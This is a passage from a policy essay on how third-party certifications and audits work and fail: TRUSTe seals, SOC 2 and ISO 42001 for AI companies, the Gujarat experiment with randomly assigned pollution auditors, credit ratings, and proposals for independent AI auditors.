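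Edelman had also predicted that TRUSTe's membership would become less trustworthy over time. Using old member lists, he calculated that the share of untrustworthy members rose from 1.8% in January 2000 to 3.4% in January 2006. These lists contain more sites than the 924 in the table, so the percentages are not comparable with the 5.4%. He also had to judge past members by their recent behaviour, which makes the trend less certain than the main result.

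### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) answered that its process was rigorous. On average, 12% of applicants did not earn the seal, and every site that earned it first had to change its policies, practices or pages.

Edelman's finding concerns the sites that passed, so the 12% figure does not rebut it. If TRUSTe turned away 12 of every 100 applicants and all 12 were untrustworthy, then at Edelman's rate about five of the remaining 88 were untrustworthy too. That would make 17 of the original 100 untrustworthy, almost seven times the rate among sites without the seal. Adverse selection would then have been severe, and TRUSTe's checks would have only partly corrected it. If instead the rejected sites were no worse than the accepted ones, rejecting them did nothing to protect visitors. The changes TRUSTe required may have improved some privacy policies, but TRUSTe did not say how big they were.

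TRUSTe also objected, reasonably, that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. SiteAdvisor looked for spam and harmful software, while TRUSTe certified privacy policies and did not restrict downloads or the number of emails a site could send. Edelman's 5.4% therefore does not measure the share of sites that broke TRUSTe's rules. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed, so he was not a neutral judge of its ratings.

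He replied that visitors take a seal as a general sign of decent business and do not study its scope. Few visitors to Maxmoolah, a member that offered "free" gifts, would have found the seal helpful. A tester gave the site a single email address, which then received 485 messages a week.

On privacy itself, Edelman cites a 2002 study by LaRose and Rifon, who scored 200 sites by hand and found that the policies of certified sites allowed more invasive data collection than those of uncertified ones. TRUSTe cleared a member called Gratis Internet after complaints in 2004. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users in breach of its own policy. TRUSTe says it publicly expelled Gratis before the attorney general sued.

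In a comment below the reply, Carolyn Hodge wrote on TRUSTe's behalf that some companies were no longer in the programme because Edelman had pointed them out. Edelman, an outsider, had used automated tests to find members that TRUSTe had let through its own checks.

### The missed annual reviews

In November 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe of deceiving consumers. TRUSTe said on its website that it rechecked every member each year, but between 2006 and January 2013 it skipped the annual review more than 1,000 times. The reviews were supposed to catch changes in how a company used data, who owned it or how it made money. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* (2015), TRUSTe also kept recertifying sites whose privacy policies called it a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in July 2008. Some of those policies still did in autumn 2013.

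TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The FTC's final order (2015) required it to pay $200,000, stop misrepresenting its certification process and keep detailed records of its children's privacy programme for ten years. The payment comes to less than $200 for each missed review, below the lowest membership fee Connolly had listed. Each violation of the order could cost TRUSTe up to $16,000.

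The FTC brought the case under its general power to stop deceptive practices, and its complaint did not allege that TRUSTe's standard was too weak. If TRUSTe had never promised annual reviews, skipping them would not have been deceptive.

### Do seals raise sales?

TRUSTe told businesses on its sales page, *What's the Difference between You and Your Competition?* (2007), that the seal would "drive revenue". The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported a survey in which 69% of web users recognised the seal and 55% said it increased their trust in a site.

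Experiments give better evidence than surveys, because people do not always shop the way they say they would. *The Value of Third-Party Assurance Seals in Online Retailing*, published in Information Systems Research in 2013, analysed 9,098 shopping sessions from a randomised experiment that a large seal provider ran at one online retailer. Visitors were more likely to buy when the provider's seal was displayed.

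Özpolat (2011), in *Two Essays on Trust in Supply Chain Management*, measured the size of the effect with a much larger dataset, also from a seal provider, covering 288,169 shopping carts at 493 online retailers. The provider showed its seal to a random half of visitors, who completed 25.1% of their carts, compared with 23.3% for visitors who did not see it. After adjusting for cart value, retailer size and other factors, Özpolat calculated that the seal raised the odds of a completed purchase by 15.5%, and estimated that it would increase a typical shop's revenue by about 11%. Without those adjustments, the completion rate was only about 7.5% higher with the seal.

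Small retailers and first-time customers accounted for more of the benefit, which fits the idea that a seal helps most when customers know little about the shop. Özpolat and Jank's later paper, *Getting the Most out of Third Party Trust Seals*, found that displaying more than two seals could reduce sales.

These experiments did not test whether the seal was accurate. The provider in Özpolat's study says it vetted retailers for financial stability, identity and track record, so they may well have deserved its seal. But each shop was equally reliable whether or not the software displayed the seal, so the extra sales it made when the seal was visible came from what shoppers believed.

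Shoppers do not necessarily trust a stricter certifier more, either. Özpolat describes a 2002 laboratory study in which Kimery and McCord tested seals from TRUSTe, the Better Business Bureau and the security company VeriSign on 622 participants. Only the TRUSTe seal increased trust. Other studies he reviews found no effect from seals, so the benefit probably varies with the seal and the setting.

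### When an inaccurate seal is just as profitable

If shoppers respond to the logo without knowing how the certifier awards it, a company earns as much from a careless audit as from a rigorous one and spends less to pass it. In that case, Carrier's argument that profit will lead companies to make safer products fails, because a company can earn the profit without doing the safety work.

Websites could also measure the seal's effect on sales much more easily than visitors could measure its accuracy. In 2009 TRUSTe began offering small businesses tests that compared their sales with and without the seal (Eddy, 2009, *TRUSTe Offers Online Privacy Solution*). To check the seal's accuracy, a visitor would have needed something like SiteAdvisor's robots and Edelman's statistics. The seal stayed on the market after Edelman published his findings and the FTC took action, and TrustArc still sells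 it.

Edelman proposed making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes if they had not taken reasonable care. TRUSTe's terms instead forbade visitors to rely on its certificates. He also suggested that regulators either require certifiers to publish complaints about their members or collect the complaints themselves. Both proposals would make careless certification more expensive, and a court or regulator would have to enforce them.

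Bad websites were fairly easy to catch, because spam arrives soon after someone types an email address into a form. A seal certifying that an AI system is safe from rare disasters would be much harder to check this way. An undeserved seal could increase sales for years before an accident exposed it.

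## SOC 2 and ISO 42001: certificates that corporate buyers demand

SOC 2, a voluntary audit of how a service company protects customer data, became a normal condition of sale in the American software industry because corporate buyers could insist on it. A company buying software can demand the auditor's full report, have its own security staff read it and refuse to sign a contract without it, whereas visitors to a website saw little more than TRUSTe's logo. AI companies are now also obtaining certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

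### What a SOC 2 report contains

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) created SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) in 2011. According to Agency, a compliance vendor, companies had been misusing SAS 70, an older type of report on financial controls, to vouch for their data security.

The AICPA's criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity (whether a system handles data completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy. Pierce (2026), who performs these audits, explains in *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* that every report covers security and the company decides whether to add the other four. Only an independent firm of certified public accountants can issue the report.

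SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the company's safeguards were well designed on a particular date. In a type 2 report, the auditor also judges whether they worked over a period of months. For example, an auditor preparing a type 1 report might confirm that a company has a procedure for closing the accounts of employees who leave. For a type 2 report, the auditor would also pick some former employees and check that the company closed their accounts.

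A SOC 2 audit gives the buyer a long report. Strictly speaking, it does not lead to a certificate, as arc42's *SOC 2* points out. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists what a type 2 report includes: the company's description of its system, management's statement that the safeguards worked, the auditor's opinion, and the auditor's tests with their results. A careful buyer can therefore find a failed test even when the auditor's opinion is favourable, which would be impossible with only a seal.

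The company has a lot of control over what the auditor examines. It writes the description of the system, and the auditor checks whether the safeguards give reasonable assurance that the company kept its own commitments to customers. The company can also leave its suppliers' safeguards out of the description. So a start-up that builds its product on another developer's AI model could have a good report that covers only its own part of the system.

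The AICPA's rules restrict a SOC 2 report to readers who know enough about the system to understand it, such as customers, prospective customers, business partners and regulators. If a hospital stores medical records with the audited company, its patients would not normally see the report.

### How purchasers made it a condition of sale

Large companies began to require SOC 2 when choosing suppliers, and the requirement spread along supply chains without a law, according to Papakonstantinou and colleagues. Sharing audit reports saves work for both customers and suppliers. If 100 customers each inspected the same 50 suppliers, they would carry out 5,000 inspections. With one shared report per supplier, 50 audits are enough, although each customer still has to read the results.

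Whether a supplier gets a report depends on how many customers ask for one. Suppose a report costs $60,000 a year, including the extra security work, and an average contract brings in $10,000 of profit. The report pays for itself if the supplier would lose more than six contracts without it. As more suppliers get reports, buyers can reject those without one and still have plenty of choice, so those suppliers risk losing more contracts. This can break the cycle in which buyers ignore an unfamiliar seal and sellers therefore don't pay for it. A few large customers can start the process, because each is valuable enough to persuade a supplier to get a report.

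Pierce describes suppliers receiving security questionnaires that end with a request for their SOC 2 report. In June 2026 Scytale, a compliance company, sent an LED truck around New York Tech Week to tell AI start-ups they were losing deals without a SOC 2 report (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals*). The campaign is advertising and does not show how many deals start-ups lost.

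Corporate buyers care about SOC 2 because a leak at a supplier exposes their data and can lead to lawsuits and angry customers. The SOC 2 criteria do not cover the risk that a supplier's AI model will help a stranger write malware.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Anda Bologa of the think tank CEPA writes that companies adopting it must assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems.

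Private certification bodies, not ISO, audit companies, and national accreditation bodies check that the certifiers are competent. Oracle, for instance, got its certificate from Schellman Compliance, which an American board has accredited. Britain's national accreditor approved its first ISO 42001 certifier, the British Standards Institution (BSI), in January 2026. Despite this oversight, the audited company still chooses and pays its certifier.

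An ISO 42001 certificate covers how a company manages AI and does not show that any particular model is safe. An auditor might confirm that a developer considered whether its chatbot could help someone build a weapon, recorded its decision and put a named manager in charge. The auditor would not have to test whether the chatbot gives that help. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Two developers could therefore follow the same procedure, reach opposite conclusions about releasing a dangerous model, and both keep their certificates.

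Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM hold ISO 42001 certificates, according to CEPA. The scope varies by company. Google's certificate covers its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app. Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement* reports that OpenAI says its certificate covers its consumer and business products and models.

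Some companies describe the certificate more carefully than others. Anthropic (2025) accurately called it independent validation that the company had a framework for identifying and reducing risks. Microsoft announced that its Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot "are validated by an independent third party", which a buyer in a hurry could easily take to mean that someone had tested the models for safety.

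With so many large suppliers certified, the certificate can't help a buyer choose the safest of them. It mostly distinguishes large suppliers from smaller companies that have not paid for an audit.

### Does the AI certificate change sales or conduct?

Most of the evidence on sales comes from companies that benefit from the certificate. BSI, which sells certification, reports that 26% of organisations are taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001, but a company can do that without being audited. When AWS announced its certificate, it quoted an executive at Snowflake, a data company and AWS customer, who said the certificate gave Snowflake confidence in AWS.

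*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study based on interviews with 15 people who work in AI auditing, testing, standards and training, contains a more specific example. An interviewee at a multinational consulting firm had asked a supplier to get a certificate, which the interviewee did not name. The process was "very intensive", but afterwards the supplier could also work with many of the firm's competitors. This shows that one buyer's demand can lead to other sales, but none of this evidence compares similar companies with and without a certificate, the way Özpolat's experiment did for online shops.

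There is even less evidence about conduct. An executive at the AI video company Synthesia told CEPA that standards had given the company a structure for managing risk, data security and privacy. One interviewee in *Going pro?* said that audited AI performs better. That may be true, but well-run companies may also be more willing to be audited, in which case the audit would explain little of the difference.

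In July 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published the first standard written to help companies comply with the AI Act. Once the European Commission recognises it, authorities will presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 does not carry that presumption, so CEPA expects companies to adopt both standards. It warns that small vendors may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors.

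### Ten instruments and few signals

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou and colleagues, July 2026) compares ten tools for governing AI. It uses public documents to rate each tool on criteria including assurance (how well someone verifies that a company has met the requirements) and market signal (whether buyers can recognise and use the result).

| Instrument | What it is | Assurance | Market signal |
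|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation and assessment tools | Intergovernmental guidance | Partial | None |
| OECD principles and guidance | Intergovernmental guidance | Partial | None |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary US guidance | Partial | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Law | Strong | Partial |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management standard | Strong | None |
| HELM Safety | Stanford test of AI models | Partial | None |
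| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | National assessment tool | Partial | Partial |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Engineering body's certification | Strong | Partial |
| Digital Trust Label | Swiss label for digital services | Strong | Strong |
| Corporate toolkits | Companies' own software, such as Microsoft's | None | None |

Only the Digital Trust Label got the top rating for market signal. Services earn the label by passing an outside audit against published criteria, according to the OECD's *Digital Trust Label*.

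The paper's ratings are judgements, and some of the low ones are unsurprising, since UNESCO did not write its recommendation to help purchasing departments compare software. The "none" for ISO/IEC 42001 seems too harsh, since suppliers advertise the certificate and CEPA calls it AI's first global trust mark. But the paper's complaint is partly that a buyer can see that two suppliers both hold the certificate without learning whose product works better or does less harm.

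Papakonstantinou and colleagues want a certificate with several levels, the higher of which would require evidence that a system benefits the people it affects. They base the idea on LEED, an American rating for green buildings with four levels. LEED avoids TRUSTe's problem with unflattering seals because even its lowest level is an award, and a building that doesn't earn one displays nothing.

They also rely on SOC 2 as a precedent for buyers driving adoption. The comparison is weaker for the higher tiers, because a bank that fears a data leak has its own reasons to demand SOC 2 but less reason to pay extra for proof that a lending program improves life in the neighbourhoods where it is used.

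The paper raises the objection that buyers may not care enough about certification, since price, convenience, speed and brand still drive many decisions. In response, it proposes building certification into purchasing rules, investors' checks, insurance prices and regulation. It describes certification as the top of three layers. Law sets the minimum, standards turn that minimum into technical requirements, and certifiers check that companies meet them.

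Investors look like promising allies but can do little so far. In the survey of 56 venture capitalists that the paper cites, only 27% felt they had enough expertise in responsible AI, whereas 74% felt confident about environmental, social and governance issues in general. Oliver Nixon, research lead at Reframe Venture, which helped run the survey, wrote in ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* that uncertainty about regulation frustrated investors more than the cost of complying. This suggests clearer law could strengthen market pressure. Nixon also reported that large companies' purchasing rules were making responsible AI a sales requirement, though Reframe offers training and tools to investors who want to act on such findings.

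The paper's publisher, the Digital Trust Council, also has an interest in its conclusion. The council's founder, Catherine Feldman, co-wrote the paper and, according to her profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, leads a project to develop certifications for trustworthy AI.

### Britain's plan to grow an audit industry

Britain has promoted AI assurance, a broad term for audits, tests and other checks, as an industry. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in the market, which contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. It forecast that this contribution would exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removed barriers to AI adoption.

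According to the roadmap, the government could not tell how good the services on sale were, and the national accreditor had not accredited any of the organisations issuing certificates of competence in AI assurance. Auditors also struggled to get information from the companies they were checking, because those companies worried about trade secrets or did not see the risks.

The government considered certifying audit methods and accrediting audit firms, but decided that the market was too immature and chose to start by building a profession. It promised £11 million for new assurance techniques, along with a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and define the skills and information auditors need. The consortium started work in June 2026 under BCS, the chartered institute for IT, as techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reported. Certifying AI products was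 outside the roadmap's scope. Better-trained auditors would help companies that have already decided to hire one, but don't give companies a reason to make that decision.

The government is a large buyer, so it could give companies a reason to get audited by requiring audits from its own suppliers. In 2024 it planned to make a tool called AI Management Essentials part of public purchasing, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace*. But companies complete that assessment themselves, so it is less demanding than SOC 2, which requires an outside accountant.

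People in the field disagree about how much demand already exists. The trade body techUK, whose members include assurance firms, says investors now require evidence of assurance and that insurers take it into account. Groves and colleagues, writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, cite evidence from 2024 that demand for third-party assurance lagged behind supply. In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute still warned of limited evidence that current approaches work, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026).

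Nearly all of the 15 people Groves and colleagues interviewed expected a more professional industry to increase confidence in AI. Two said that companies did not have enough incentive to adopt assurance without regulation and liability. That is too few to represent practitioners in general, but other interviews support the same view. Two interviewees thought the market worked better in well-regulated industries. One of them gave banking and healthcare as examples, and also described large companies that wanted assurance because they feared fines or exclusion from the European market. In such cases, purchasers want an audit because of a law, even if no law requires one.

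One interviewee who works on certifying AI auditors wanted compulsory annual audits from 2027, but most interviewees doubted they could count on regulation because governments were moving towards deregulation.

Groves and colleagues use car safety to show what companies can achieve without being forced. Volvo developed the three-point seat belt in 1959, tested it in crashes and gave up its patent rights. Other manufacturers adopted it, and Britain made belts compulsory in new cars in 1965. As a warning, they cite Volkswagen, which fitted diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests until American regulators exposed it in 2015. Volvo could sell safety to its customers because a seat belt protects the people in the car, including the buyer. Volkswagen's customers had little reason to check their cars' emissions, since exhaust fumes mostly harm everyone else.

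Corporate buyers also have no influence over a model that a developer never sells. An interviewee who tests AI models worried that companies treat safety as something to deal with before a product launch, even though a model with catastrophic capabilities could be dangerous while only the developer's staff are using it.

### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up that sells software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and similar documents, of faking compliance. The writer, deepdelver (2026), alleged in *Delve* that the company fabricated evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions for them and used overseas firms that approved whatever they received. According to Sacra's investor note *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*, 493 reports were allegedly near-identical.

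Delve disputes the allegations. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that the company attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Infinity Compliance reported that Delve's chief executive called the claims "falsified" and "AI-generated". Templates could explain why reports on similar companies share much of their wording, but they would not explain invented evidence, if there was any.

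A purchaser would have had trouble noticing the alleged pattern, because it normally sees reports only from companies it is considering buying from. The AICPA also restricts who may read these reports, so few people can compare hundreds of them. A purchaser that only checks whether a supplier has a report would not notice an empty one either. If most purchasers work like that, suppliers do best by buying the fastest and cheapest report, and SOC 2 becomes vulnerable to the adverse selection that affected TRUSTe.

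The market did react once the allegations were public. Sacra expected that Delve's customers would have to redo their certifications and that established competitors would gain business. But according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), companies that relied on flawed reports may themselves face legal liability, even if they believed the reports were sound.

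In August the compliance firm RISCPoint compared the whole SOC 2 market to Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, in *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026). RISCPoint has an interest in making cheaper competitors look bad, and the allegations against one company cannot show how common poor audits are. But compliance software can add a conflict of interest that Andersen did not have. If a software company refers its customers to particular auditors, those auditors depend for future work on both the software company and the companies they audit. An auditor who fails too many of the software company's customers could lose all of them at once.

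## Gujarat: an experiment in who chooses and pays the auditor

Factories in Gujarat, a state in western India, used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and two colleagues ran an experiment in which about half of 473 factories instead got an auditor picked at random and paid by someone else. They found, in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), that this cut false reports of compliance by 80% and that the factories then polluted less. The experiment is better evidence on the client-pays model than Enron or TRUSTe, because the economists assigned factories to the two systems at random.

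### Reports that cost less than the measurements

In 1995 farmers sued the state government for failing to stop factories dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. Gujarat's High Court responded by ordering yearly audits of heavily polluting factories. The demand for audits therefore came from people who lived with the pollution, not from the factories' customers.

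An auditor spent about a day at the factory in each of three seasons, sampled its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. On paper, the rules were strict. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the board could bar an auditor who filed a false report. A factory that submitted no audit risked closure.

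But the factory hired and paid the auditor, and the low prices suggest that many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements. Auditors and factory owners told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Factories that stayed in the old system during the experiment paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000. A factory that only wants a clean report has no use for the skipped measurements, so a lenient auditor could please the client and undercut an honest competitor.

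The board thought the reports under this system were too unreliable to act on. Factory owners sued unsuccessfully to end the audits, arguing that the board ignored them anyway.

### Four changes at once

The researchers worked with the board to put 233 factories under new rules, while 240 carried on as before. They picked an auditor at random for each of the 233, and the factory could not choose another. They also paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from money raised for the study, enough to cover the average cost of an honest audit and leave a small profit.

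Staff from independent engineering colleges then rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They visited unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew the odds of a recheck but not where one would happen.

In the second year the researchers tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the rechecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

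Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe for a clean report. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would keep bringing in business, even with some rechecks. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling, an honest auditor would lose money. Because the changes were introduced together, nobody can tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution in the new system jumped just as the bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect, but something else may have changed at the same time.

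### What the rechecks found

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some factories in the old system, without warning the auditors or telling the board the results. The gap between the auditors' reports and the rechecks was clearest for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors in the old system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit, but the rechecks found that 59% did. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

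| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The auditors probably made up figures that looked plausible. If factories had instead been cleaning up just enough to comply, the rechecks would have clustered in the same band. Auditors apparently invented readings even for some very clean factories, whose true readings were far below the reported ones, because inventing a number is cheaper than measuring.

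Across all the pollutants, auditors in the old system reported about 85% of readings as within the limits, compared with 56% in the rechecks, so they falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. In the new system, false reports fell by 80%, to about 5% of readings. Auditors in the new system still reported too many readings just under the limit, as the table shows.

### The same auditors in both systems

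The new system paid better, so it might have attracted better auditors. Duflo and colleagues could test this because some firms worked in both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. Comparing each firm's audits across the two systems removes differences in skill or honesty between firms. A firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance when it audited a factory in the new system.

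This is the most telling result in the study because it shows that the auditors' conduct depended on how they were hired and paid. The same firm measured and reported pollution when it had a reason to, while giving its other clients more flattering figures in the same months. Extra income doesn't explain the difference, since a firm could have spent the money on better work for all its clients. Training doesn't explain it either, since Gujarat's auditors already had the kind of qualifications and certificates that Britain now hopes to develop for AI auditors.

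The comparison is less conclusive about how much more accurately these firms reported in the new system. It uses about 13,000 readings from audit reports, but only about 1,100 could be matched with rechecks. In that smaller sample, the same firms underreported less in the new system, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12).

### Less pollution from the worst factories

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%.

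Nearly all of the average improvement was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system also account for part of the gap. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate dropped to 0.11. They prefer the larger figure because those factories had a history of violations and their other samples were also dirty.

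The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The reductions came from the dirtiest factories, probably because of how the board applied penalties. It threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in under 10% of cases when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% when a reading was over ten times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to spend money on cleaning up, even if its auditor reported honestly.

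The researchers also tested more frequent government inspections, with less clear results. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a 2013 report to 3ie by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, gives a preliminary finding that doubling inspections from two to four a year led to more citations but no significant fall in pollution. They suggest that several steps still separated an inspection from a punishment. The estimate is too uncertain to show that audits work better than inspections, but it suggests that finding more violations is not enough to reduce pollution.

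The researchers tentatively estimate that the new audits cost about $1,300 per factory, including clean-up equipment, and that the benefits of lower pollution were worth $7,300. Most of the benefit would go to people outside the factories, so an owner considering only the firm's own costs and gains would not have bought the stricter audit.

### What Gujarat kept

The board approved the reforms in 2012 but had to wait until 2015 for the court's permission. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random across the state, and factories pay a fixed price. But as of 2019, 3ie reported, officials were still reviewing the audit reports themselves instead of sending experts to repeat the measurements on site. Without these rechecks, a factory can bribe its assigned auditor with less risk of getting caught, so the experiment's results may not hold for the system Gujarat adopted.

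Pollution boards in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on similar schemes but changed nothing. Unlike Gujarat, they had no court order requiring audits and no existing supply of auditors.

India has since made random assignment of auditors a national requirement, under Rule 13 of the Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025. Another rule leaves fees to later guidelines. But auditors' duties also include audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company behind the project. If companies can use that clause to pick an auditor for a compulsory audit, the old conflict of interest would return. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary, warns that gaps in the rules on authority and transparency could damage the auditors' credibility.

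### Credit ratings and the client who pays

Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, have worked under both payment models, so their history offers another test. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Before 1974 Moody's gave higher ratings. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared, but only for bonds whose issuers probably paid larger fees or had more to gain from a good rating.

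The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category. This increase doesn't prove S&P became less accurate, since a company that hires an agency may also show it more private information. The ratings of mortgage investments before the 2008 crisis are stronger evidence against the agencies. The three largest agencies doubled their yearly revenue between 2002 and 2007, to more than $6 billion, mostly by rating complex financial products. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that Moody's and S&P had let Wall Street influence their analysis for the sake of this income. The Center for Public Integrity recounts that Moody's downgraded $5.2 billion of mortgage bonds in July 2007, and that the agencies cut thousands more ratings over the following months.

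The agencies blamed the complexity of these products. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, tested that explanation on simpler loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's rating falls. In one such loan to Disney, a cut from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing, while a further cut to A- could have cost it up to $225,000 a year. A one-standard-deviation increase in the cost of a downgrade made the downgrade about 26% less likely in any quarter, whereas the cost would have made no difference if agencies ignored their clients' interests.

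The two agencies later paid large settlements to the US government and promised to protect the quality of their ratings. Herpfer and Maturana found no improvement afterwards in data through 2016. So neither the damage to the agencies' reputations in 2008 nor the later legal penalties seem to have removed the bias.

Some buyers did notice it. Banks set their margin, the interest they charge above a benchmark rate, about 6% higher than average on loans where the agency's conflict was one standard deviation greater, which adds 0.06 percentage points to a margin of 1 point. They also sold these loans more often, and the investors who bought them, such as mutual funds, did not demand the same extra return. Expert buyers can therefore protect themselves from a biased audit and leave less expert buyers with the risk.

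Having investors pay does not guarantee neutrality either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises preliminary evidence that raters lean towards ratings that suit their clients' existing investments, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors. An agency that depended on neither side would avoid both biases. Issuers still pay for their own ratings, although Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission after the crisis to study a system for assigning agencies to complex financial products. According to the law firm Orrick, the commission's December 2012 report compared this system with two alternatives and recommended a roundtable discussion.

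### Assigned auditors for AI

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) draw on the Gujarat experiment to argue that AI companies should not choose or directly pay their auditors. They propose having a regulator or an accreditation body choose the auditors, or paying auditors from a central fund. They also suggest an oversight board that could discipline auditors and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit.

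Their example of what goes wrong is HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants. HireVue commissioned an audit that covered the documents for only one of its assessments and did not independently test the company's data or models. Readers of the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. An honest auditor could have done everything HireVue asked and still told the public very little, so whoever assigns the auditor should also decide what the audit covers.

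The fixed fee looks like the easiest change to copy. A compulsory levy on AI companies, one of the options Brundage and colleagues want studied, could fill the fund. But the right fee would be harder to set for AI audits. Gujarat's auditors took a standard set of samples, so the cost of an honest audit was easy to estimate. The work of auditing an AI company varies far more, and an auditor whose fee is too low will be tempted to skip tests, as Gujarat's auditors skipped measurements.

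Random assignment requires a pool of auditors who can do the same work. More than 30 firms took part in each year of the Gujarat experiment, but few organisations can test the most capable AI models, and a developer will worry about opening its systems to one it did not choose. Auditors also need time to learn how a complicated company works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year in such cases. However, Raji and colleagues cite a study of nearly 17,000 supplier inspections in which auditors were more lenient with factories they had visited before.

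Rechecks would in one respect be simpler for AI than for smoke. The gas that an auditor sampled is gone by the time the second team arrives, but a developer can save an exact copy of a model for them to test. If an auditor reports that a chatbot refuses 98% of requests for help with malware, the second team can repeat those requests. Rechecking auditors and paying them for accuracy both work much less well for judgements about the chance of a catastrophe, because there is no true reading to compare those judgements with.

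A possible way around this comes from a 2012 theoretical paper that Duflo and colleagues cite. In it, Rahman proposed that whoever hires an inspector should sometimes change the thing being inspected and see whether the inspector reports the change. For AI, a regulator could have an expert hide a dangerous flaw in a test copy of a model and see whether the auditor finds it. This would measure the auditor's skill and honesty without waiting for a disaster, but only for the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant.

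These remedies need someone with authority over the companies. The issuer of a voluntary seal could require assigned auditors in its contracts, but a company that wanted to pick its own could go to a rival issuer. Large customers could prevent this by refusing reports from auditors the supplier had chosen, though they would have little reason to do so for harms that affect other people. Gujarat had a court order and a regulator that could shut factories down. Even there, about three in ten of the factories in the experiment submitted no audit in a given year, often saying the requirement did not apply to them.

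## New York City's hiring-software audits: how firms lawfully avoid a rule

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required yearly bias audits of some hiring software. Researchers who checked 391 employers that autumn found only 18 audits. Many of the other employers may have broken no law, because the requirement covers only those that rely heavily on the software, and each employer judges for itself whether it does. Factories in Gujarat often skipped their audit in a similar way, by saying that the requirement did not apply to them.

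### What the law requires

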